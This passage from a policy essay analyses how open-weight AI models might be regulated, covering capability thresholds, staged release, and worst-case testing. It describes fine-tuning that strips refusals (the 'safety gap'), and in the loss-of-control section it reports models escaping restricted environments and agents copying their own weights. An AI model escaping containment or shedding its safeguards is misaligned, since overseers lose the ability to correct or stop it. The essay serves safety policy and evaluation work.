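New York's legislature originally took a broader approach. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 treated the theft or accidental release of weights as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. A deliberate release was not an incident, so a developer would not have had to report publishing weights whose leak would have been reportable. That version also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban could have prevented a dangerous open release, but the governor's amendments removed it, and the law that takes effect in January largely follows California's text. The thresholds in Illinois's SB 315 do not depend on how a company releases its model either.

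If the law treats all releases alike, legislators do not have to define "open", which has proved hard in the EU, and a company cannot escape its duties by posting the weights online. It also avoids singling out a practice that most users value. But the same duties give less protection against open models when they assume that the developer still controls the model. A state that relies on disclosure and incident reports can learn from mistakes with closed models, while for open models most of the benefit has to come from what the developer does before publication, and these laws let the developer decide whether to publish.

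### Testing open and closed models alike

A stronger form of equal treatment would require tests before any release. Anthropic took this position in a July 2026 post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the time, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting open models banned to protect its sales. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and added that banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals.

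Instead, he proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier because their developers lose control of them, but he wants the tests to determine whether a particular model is more dangerous and whether its developer can reduce the danger. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

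As in the example of Alder, the rules for open weights depend heavily on which version of a model the testers examine. They could test the released version or what an attacker could turn it into. Either test could be described as neutral, but the two would lead to very different rules.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would go beyond the state laws: the draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. For open weights, a power to block a release matters more than a power to halt a service,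 provided the government can use it before publication. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

Amodei (2026) has since outlined his own proposal for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of them is specific to open weights. Embedded evaluators would suit open developers well, since the evaluators could examine a model before its weights were released. But he introduces the first principle by saying that Anthropic has long sought risk assessments for "commercially released models". Legislators who borrowed this phrase would have to specify whether it covers weights that a company gives away.

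### The case for acting earlier on open weights

Testing can fail, and the cost of a failure depends on whether anyone can correct it. Suppose that testers clear a model that can in fact help with a serious kind of attack. The expected harm is roughly

*expected harm = p × r × t*

where *p* is the probability that testers make this mistake, *r* is the harm per month while attackers can use the model, and *t* is the number of months before the ability stops being useful to them. A company that hosts the model might notice the misuse and block it within a month. If it had published the weights, attackers could keep using them until defences caught up, which might take two years. With the same *r*, the open release would do 24 times as much expected harm. To hold the two risks equal, a regulator would have to demand a *p* that was 24 times lower for the open model.

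The figures are invented, but the formula shows what supporters of stricter treatment have to establish. A regulator could lower *p* through stricter rules for open weights, such as requiring more tests, setting the danger line further below the level that worries it, or starting its review earlier in development. If the model is too weak to do harm, *r* is zero and multiplying by 24 changes nothing, so the argument gives no reason to burden small models. The value of *t* also depends on the kind of attack. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, but a population can take years to protect itself against a new virus.

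Critics of early restrictions can also question whether *r* is the same for both kinds of release. Attackers who run a model themselves avoid monitoring, which raises *r*, but the largest models need expensive hardware, which lowers it. Defenders can also use the open model. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government collect evidence on their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. Models have become much more capable since then, so its judgement about the risks is out of date, but its advice to monitor them still makes sense.

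### The industry letter and who benefits

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. The letter was a response to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The companies argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

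Anthropic accepted the economic points, including that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. It also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with companies that distil their rivals' models. It disputed the claims about safeguards and defence because the opposite seemed at least as likely. Amodei gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

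For software, the companies have a stronger case. Defenders own the systems under attack and can search them for flaws with the same model an attacker would use. But publication gives both sides the model on the same day. Executive Order 14409 is meant to give defenders a head start through early access for trusted partners and a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. A small water company may need that time, since it will take longer to install a patch than a criminal will take to try an attack. Defenders who would never be on a list of trusted partners still benefit from broad access. Early access followed by open release would serve defenders best, and neither a permanent ban nor immediate publication provides that.

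Each side has a commercial interest, but what a company sells does not reliably predict which side it will take. Nvidia gains when more people run models on their own chips. A closed-model company gains if rules slow down open-weight rivals, which give away what it sells. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* made this second point about OpenAI, which had called in June for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. It argued that mandatory reviews by an American agency would favour large, well-funded companies and could lead to severe restrictions on cheaper Chinese models. Yet OpenAI and Google both signed the letter in defence of open weights in July, although they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

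Amodei wrote that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but that this had never been his goal. A post on X, archived by The Code, defends Anthropic's record in more detail. It says that the tests Anthropic has proposed would be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind the frontier, which would help challengers, including open-weight developers. This is a fair answer for a challenger that stays behind, but one that catches up, as Moonshot nearly did with Kimi K3, would face the same tests as Anthropic without the income from a large hosted service.

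A fixed testing bill of, say, $5 million would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but it could stop a small laboratory from publishing a model at all. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage for large companies by funding the tests, publishing the criteria and letting small developers use government facilities. They could take these steps without exempting a dangerous model because its developer is poor. A secret standard shown mainly to large companies would increase their advantage.

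### Tiered release

A developer can release a model in steps. It might start with government testers and a few trusted partners, then offer a hosted service to vetted customers, then open that service to everyone and finally publish the weights. The developer can stop or go back after any step except the last. The Code of Practice lists this approach as an example of a safety measure, including the option of not making the weights downloadable at first.

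OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own replica of the full model in August, and estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in computing. The delay gave OpenAI time to study how people used the smaller versions, but it could not keep the full model's abilities from the public once others could reproduce them.

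The same limits apply today. The gap between the best closed and open models is now three months, so a developer that delayed publication by nine months might publish something obsolete. A small laboratory may also be unable to afford to host a large model. Customers who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot fine-tune it to remove its refusals, so a few months without incident on a hosted service do not show that the weights are safe to publish. Testers with access to the weights would need to try such fine-tuning separately.

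A short delay can still be useful if the developer commits in advance to what would stop the release. If a model is good at finding software flaws, 30 days of early access could let defenders patch the worst ones, which would strengthen the case for publication. The same delay would do little against a biological threat with no vaccine. A rule on tiered release would therefore have to tie each step to evidence about a particular danger, such as completed patches or the results of an attempt to strip the safeguards. A fixed waiting period for every open model would delay many harmless ones and allow some dangerous ones to be released too soon.

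## Which capabilities make a model dangerous, and where the line is set

A rule that ties a model's release to evidence of danger must specify which abilities are dangerous and at what level. Leading developers set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, while European law compares a model with the best ones available. The choice matters for open-weight models because released copies keep their abilities as newer models overtake them, so a model can fall behind the best ones and still exceed a capability threshold.

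### How developers build a threshold

A developer starts with a harm, such as a deliberate epidemic, then lists the steps a person would have to complete to cause it and looks for the one at which most people would fail. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for the abilities that most directly determine whether someone can cause the harm. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger, however good its answers are. Since nobody can safely test the harm itself, the developer needs a substitute test for the hard step and a score that counts as crossing the threshold.

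The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a biological threshold called "High". A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help novices, people with only basic technical training, create a known biological or chemical threat. Creating one involves planning, obtaining materials, producing the agent and releasing it. Much of the difficulty is practical, because laboratory work fails for reasons that written instructions leave out, and a novice has no experienced colleague to ask. One suitable test is therefore whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, published the same month, has 322 questions of this kind. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

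Such a score does not show that a novice with o3 could produce a virus. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes more direct evidence, a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would bring significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8 times would bring very little. The result was just below 2.8 times, but Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway because it was too close to that figure to rule out the danger.

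Criminals already break into networks, but each attack takes skilled people time. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks if it removes that limit on scale, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws on its own. OpenAI's system cards from late 2025 describe three tests, which use hacking puzzles, known flaws in real web applications, and a simulated network where the model must chain several steps together. OpenAI treated strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level. It first applied the level to a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack.

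So neither company could determine the answer from a score alone. A legislator who adopted one of these thresholds would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. An inconclusive test delays the release if developers must show that a model is below the threshold, but lets it go ahead if the regulator must show that the model is above it. A mistaken release of open weights is permanent. Developers should also be able to run the test themselves, which they cannot do with the classified American benchmark for cyberattacks.

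### The European comparison with the most advanced models

The AI Act's criterion for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act does not set a level of ability at any particular harmful task. In its guidelines, the European Commission explains that it does not interpret the term as a fixed level and expects the level to change as models improve and risks evolve. The Commission can adopt detailed rules on which benchmarks and other tools to use for the comparison.

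The law covers a model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, however little compute its developer used. But in its answers to questions from companies, the European Commission says it does not expect developers of models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, a capable but efficiently trained model such as Kimi K2 therefore enters the category only if the Commission designates it.

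The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Either way, the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The opening criteria, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter in *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The remaining criteria are benchmark results, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, access to tools, reach in the EU market and the number of registered users.

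Several of these criteria share the weaknesses of a compute threshold. Evidence of what a model can do is more useful, and the European Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. For an open-weight model, officials would have to consider tools the developer never supplied, because anyone can connect a downloaded model to a web browser or a program that runs code.

The criteria for reach fit open models badly. The Act presumes a high impact on the market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company that hosts its model has a list of such customers. But nobody has to register with the developer to download a public file, so thousands of European businesses could use an open-weight model that has no registered users. The Commission could still find that the model has a high impact, but it would need other evidence, such as customer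 numbers from companies that host the model. Download counts would be a poor substitute because one business may download a model hundreds of times and another may copy it internally.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) do not name any designated model, open or closed. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*, the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The absence of a model's name is therefore weak evidence that the Commission has not designated it.

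Designations might be slow for ordinary reasons. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and in November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, weapons and other risks. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the designation criteria. Officials can designate a model without those rules, but developers have little beyond the Annex to help them predict the decision.

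### When the frontier moves past a model

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model in January that can help a novice complete the hardest step on a biological pathway. No other model is better, so it has high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. A year later, the best closed models are far ahead, and it is no longer among the most advanced. Every copy can still give the same help, and running one is probably cheaper.

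Under the Act, such a model can leave the category in two ways. If the European Commission designated the model, its developer can request a reassessment after six months, giving what the Commission calls "objective, detailed and new reasons" why the model no longer presents systemic risk. A large advance by rivals could arguably be such a reason. If the model is covered by the compute presumption, the Commission can raise the threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ operations would remove Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption without any change to the model's weights.

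A more serious problem is that a dangerous open-weight model may never enter the category. The best open-weight model trails the best closed ones, so on a strict reading it may never match the most advanced models, however dangerous the whole field becomes. The guidelines allow a looser reading, because their test is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, but they do not specify how far behind it can be. If closed models with filters and account checks crossed a biological danger line last year, the first open-weight model to cross the same line deserves scrutiny even if it ranks tenth in the world.

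A purely relative line can also cover too many models, because some will always count as leading even if none is dangerous. GPT-2 was among the most advanced text generators of 2019, but it would have been little help in attacking a hospital's network.

Still, comparing models has an advantage over working from a list of dangers, because unanticipated abilities are most likely to appear at the frontier, and officials who start there do not have to predict them. The threshold should also be able to rise if society learns to cope. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the models that count may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation" to advanced AI. However, the state of the art can advance much faster than society adapts. A new model can double the best benchmark score in a month, but that does not help hospitals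 install software patches or countries stockpile vaccines.

An absolute line stays at a given level of ability, such as getting a novice past the hard step, so it covers the January model for as long as that model can do this. The drawback is that as training becomes cheaper, more models will cross the line, including those of small companies and universities. Models will also reach the top of any fixed test, and a fixed list of harms will miss new ones. Regulators would have to replace the tests. They could also raise the line when defences improve, but they should require evidence of that improvement, because a rival model's higher score is no reason to think a weapon has become less harmful.

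An absolute threshold works better than a comparison with the frontier for deciding whether an open-weight model is dangerous. The comparison can still help decide which models to test first, if it includes models just behind the frontier.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues combines both kinds of line. It applies only to open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier. This test is relative, so a model can drop out of scope as others improve. For models in scope, it adopts red and yellow lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published in July. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. The lines cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation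 and loss of control.

Developers lose most of their controls over a model when they release its weights, so Tse and colleagues want a different margin of safety for open-weight models. They estimate this margin from four dimensions.

The *deployment environment* is the setting in which people use the model, including the field of work, the local law, the users and any oversight. A company that hosts a model can configure it the same way for every customer, but published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unsupervised private project. A change in any part of the environment can alter the risk even if the model's abilities stay the same.

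A *threat source* is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, including attackers, human error, faulty connections between systems and misaligned goals in the model itself. The framework divides the people who might misuse a model into four groups, and an open release makes the model available to all of them at once. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

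*Enabling capability* is what the model can do without additional safeguards. Under the framework, evaluators may assess a closed model as the service the company intends to run, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open model, they assess what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, which is the idea behind worst-case testing.

*Societal resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Better software defences, DNA suppliers' checks on customer orders, and public education about misinformation all contribute to it. Open weights can also contribute by helping defenders.

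The exposure a release creates depends on the environment, the threat sources and the enabling capability. A model crosses the threshold when this exposure exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could therefore be acceptable in three years, once defences have improved.

The framework then sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously alters the model, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation and basic safety practices. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. A model that crosses a red line goes into the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones its release until a new evaluation. If a published model later moves into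 the red zone, other organisations have to limit the damage.

Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the framework's example of a staged release. The company cited dual-use risks, meaning the same abilities can serve good and harmful ends. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations.

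### Whether open release lowers the line

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability, as released, than a closed model does as deployed. This could mean that the threshold itself is lower for open models, or only that the released version doesn't show everything the weights can do.

Take an imaginary scale of ability at a dangerous task, with the danger line at 60. A model scores 70 without its safeguards and 40 with them. While its developer hosts it and the safeguards hold, users get a model that scores 40, which is below the line. If the developer publishes the weights, the downloaded version still scores 40, but an attacker who fine-tunes away the refusals gets 70. A regulator can test the stripped model against the line of 60, or test the released version against a lower line:

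*line for the released version = danger line − gap between stripped and released scores*

Here the lower line is 60 − 30 = 30, and the model fails either test. The danger line has not moved, because the lower figure only makes up for safeguards that the attacker can remove.

Setting one lower line for the released versions of all open models would work badly because the gap between released and stripped scores varies. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. If the line were 30, a small model that scored 35 as released and 45 when stripped would fail, although neither version was dangerous. A large model that scored 25 as released and 75 when stripped would pass, although its stripped version was dangerous. Measuring the stripped version's ability directly avoids both mistakes.

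Under the framework, there is also a reason to lower the danger line itself, because openness makes the deployment environment more permissive and lets more people attempt an attack. Suppose that 5 would-be attackers a year get past a host's checks, while 500 could use a public copy. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed, the public copy leads to 100 times as many successful attacks. To keep the number of successful attacks the same, a regulator would have to accept only a less capable model that gave each attacker a much smaller chance of success. Even a perfect test of the stripped model would not remove this difference, because it comes from the number of attackers.

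How far the line should move depends on the harm. Publishing a model may add many attackers if ordinary users can complete the attack with a laptop, but few if it needs scarce equipment or a large team, and those with enough resources might have obtained a similar model anyway. Tse and colleagues also accept that users of open models might work together to find threats, which could justify higher thresholds over time. Their case for a permanently lower line is therefore weaker than the one for testing what attackers can extract.

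Lowering the danger line for an open model because its refusals can be removed may penalise it twice for one weakness. The hosted model's score of 40 includes the benefit of monitoring and refusals, while the open model's stripped score of 70 already excludes it. Someone who judges the open model by that stripped score can fairly lower the line only for differences that the test leaves out, such as the number of people who can try.

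European law treats safeguards more simply. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove any model from the systemic-risk category, but it considers them later, when the developer must show that it has reduced the risk. Open and closed models can then have the same threshold for requiring a safety assessment, even if the assessment reaches different conclusions about releasing them. Under such a system, a lower threshold for open-weight models might still be justified because more attackers could use them, but not because their safeguards are weaker.

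### Turning four dimensions into a legal standard

Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together rather than setting a separate test for each. This is reasonable advice for a company deciding whether to publish a model, because the dimensions affect one another. A modest ability that millions can use against an undefended target may be more dangerous than a greater ability whose target is well protected. But a law that fined developers for getting this judgement wrong would not meet Schuett's requirement that people can tell, from information they normally have, whether a law covers them.

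Societal resilience would be the hardest part of the framework to apply. The framework refers to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but published weights reach all societies at once. A developer in Beijing or Paris cannot easily measure how well hospitals in every other country protect their networks. Using the least prepared country as the standard might block nearly every capable release, while using the developer's own country would ignore many of the people exposed to the risk.

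Laws sometimes rely on overall judgements. Annex XIII lists factors without weights or pass marks, and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the preamble's instruction to make an "overall assessment" of them. But the Commission is responsible for making this judgement, and a designated developer's duties start only when the Commission informs it. A company does not break the law merely by weighing the factors differently beforehand.

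A legislator could make the framework more precise by settling some of its dimensions in advance. The law could assume that published weights will reach all four groups of users and run without monitoring, which would fix the environment and most of the threat sources. A public authority could review resilience each year and set a danger line for each kind of harm. Developers would then have to test only what someone could extract from their model. This would be less accurate in unusual cases, but a small company could learn before releasing anything whether the law applied.

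The red zone already points in this direction, since crossing a specific red line suspends a release. It is less clear how this rule fits with the overall judgement. If strong defences can make a dangerous ability acceptable, the red line cannot depend on ability alone. A law based on the framework would have to state whether resilience can justify releasing a model that crosses a red line, or can only help decide where to draw the line.

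### Leaving out loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The framework's risk identification covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than offering a model through a service does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, the red zone refers to the red lines in Framework 2.0, including those for loss of control. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release because of a risk that the developer was not told to identify at the first stage.

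Their reason for leaving out loss of control suits a document about what openness adds to existing risks, but not a law that defines dangerous models. A legislator first needs to know whether a model can evade control, because one that can is dangerous whether or not publication adds to the danger. The European Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, with no exception for open models.

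Publication could also plausibly make the problem worse. Nobody could shut down every copy of a published model that evades its restrictions. Users can fine-tune away a model's tendency to accept correction, deliberately or by accident, and give the altered version tools and long-running tasks. An agent built on an open-weight model could download the weights and set up a copy elsewhere if it had a computer to run them on, whereas an agent built on a closed model would also need stolen weights.

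The known incidents do not yet show whether open-weight models breach containment more often than closed ones. In November 2026 the European Commission reported that its AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had done so. Both companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so these cases show only that closed models can get out of restricted environments. Open weights also let outside researchers look for such behaviour and for ways to prevent it. Every capable model could be tested for loss of control in the meantime, and a lower threshold for open ones can wait until there is evidence that release increases the risk.

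## Testing the model as released or as others can modify it

The same weights can fall below or above a capability threshold, depending on whether testers remove the safeguards first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The model scored zero on one exam about the stages of creating a biological weapon because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure how much biology it knew. After the researchers fine-tuned the model, it scored above their estimate of about 20% for human experts.

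A model picks up most of its knowledge early in training. Developers later teach it to refuse some questions, but this leaves most of the knowledge in place. Refusals offer some protection on a hosted service, where users cannot reach the weights. Once the weights are published, a refusal shows only how the model responds to the least determined users. Tse and colleagues therefore treat tests that only send prompts to a model as a lower bound on its worst behaviour. They want developers to use worst-case testing, which means modifying the model as an attacker would and then measuring what it can do.

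### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much the two kinds of test can differ. They wanted to know how well a model would answer truly dangerous requests, but found no benchmark that paired such requests with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky in itself. They combined two safer measurements instead:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

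*safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards*

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the researchers scored whichever answer the model gave the highest probability, so refusals could not lower accuracy. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests, including 283 about biological weapons, that the model helps with.

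The tests covered ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models helped with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered versions helped with up to 95%. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest Llama models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise by about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.9) for the smallest and about 0.77 (0.85 × 0.9) for the largest.

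With their safeguards intact, the models scored about the same at every size, because the larger ones had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A regulator who tested only the released versions would have found the 405-billion-parameter model about as safe as the one-billion-parameter model.

These results are better evidence that the gap grows than of how dangerous any model is. A model that guessed at random among four answers and complied with everything would still score 0.25, which inflates the small models' scores. The formula also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones. Both model families date from 2024 and had ordinary refusal training, so the gap might be narrower for a model with safeguards designed to survive modification.

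### Modifiability in American and European law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The definition included any such model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" this performance. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards".

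The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) explained the reason for the clause soon afterwards. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one could cost a few hundred dollars, and companies' refusal training was easy to undo.

The order did not define "easily". It mainly required companies to report to the government on training, security and test results, and the Commerce Department was supposed to set the technical conditions that triggered reporting. Until it did so, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies could therefore work out whether they had to report without anyone deciding what counted as an easy modification.

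President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. A classified cyberattack benchmark will determine the definition, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials will test models before or after modification.

Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" and the way a developer releases a model among the factors that influence systemic risk. Recitals help officials and courts interpret a law but create no duties, and the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model do not repeat the phrase. The American clause could bring a model into scope because of what others might turn it into, whereas under the European rules a model enters the category through its compute or its capabilities,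 and removable safeguards then count towards how serious its risks are.

Neither text describes the person doing the modifying. A hobbyist with a few hundred dollars can stop a model from refusing, but making it better at biology is much harder. A lawyer could fairly argue that a million-dollar project by specialists, which is roughly what OpenAI tested, is not an "easy" modification.

### The gpt-oss study

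Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best training methods.

The researchers first produced a version that almost never refused requests and did as well as the original on general benchmarks. They then tried to maximise the model's ability in biology, by training it on specialist material and on using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that fine-tuning would not bring it much closer.

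They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On the four main biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss compared as follows:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
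| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

Experts scored 54% on the published protocols, and gpt-oss scored lower even after training aimed at that skill. Results were less reassuring on a separate set of tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

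The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking hardly improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a good approach, and more practice at hacking did not fix them.

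OpenAI released the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision, as did safeguards and the likely routes to harm. They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not advance the frontier much. The biology result mattered most because OpenAI had recently treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in that field.

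The study also lists reasons a real attacker might do better. The researchers used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The study estimates the worst case much better than a refusal test does, but the true worst case could still be higher.

### Criticism of the study

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI report separately how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as carried out and one more as partly addressed.

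The request that OpenAI only partly addressed is the most important for a regulator. METR asked which scores would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor its reasoning. Outsiders know that gpt-oss generally scored below o3 and that o3 was below the threshold, but not how far below. They have reason to ask, because o3 had already beaten the expert mark in three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of finding errors in published protocols, so the judgment that o3 was below the threshold depended heavily on that test.

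In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a comparison with an unpublished draft.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object to how OpenAI reached its decision on gpt-oss. OpenAI compared the model with others already available, which they call a moving target, and used an internal framework without external oversight. However, outsiders did examine the method, and some of their advice changed the tests, though none of them had the power to delay the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests, so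 the public knows more about the risks of gpt-oss than about those of its rivals.

### Testing since gpt-oss

Most open-weight developers have not followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none. Some of the families that fell short may well be harmless, but without suitable tests a regulator would struggle to tell which ones.

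Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks in five domains and found that open models were falling further behind the American frontier. Such a comparison helps officials decide which models to examine first. To decide whether a regulation should cover a model, they would also need to know how well it performs at biology or hacking after someone has fine-tuned it for those tasks.

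In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues say that worst-case tests are necessary before an open release and that auditors need full access to the weights to run them. Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, made such a test possible when it let vetted partners examine GLM-5.3 before publication. A law could make that step compulsory, provided it specified what the testers had to do.

### Choosing the attacker

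Each of the framework's four groups of users calls for a different test. Testers would leave the weights unchanged to imitate ordinary users, but they would need a budget like the original developer's to imitate well-resourced actors. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker falls somewhere between the professional teams and the well-resourced actors.

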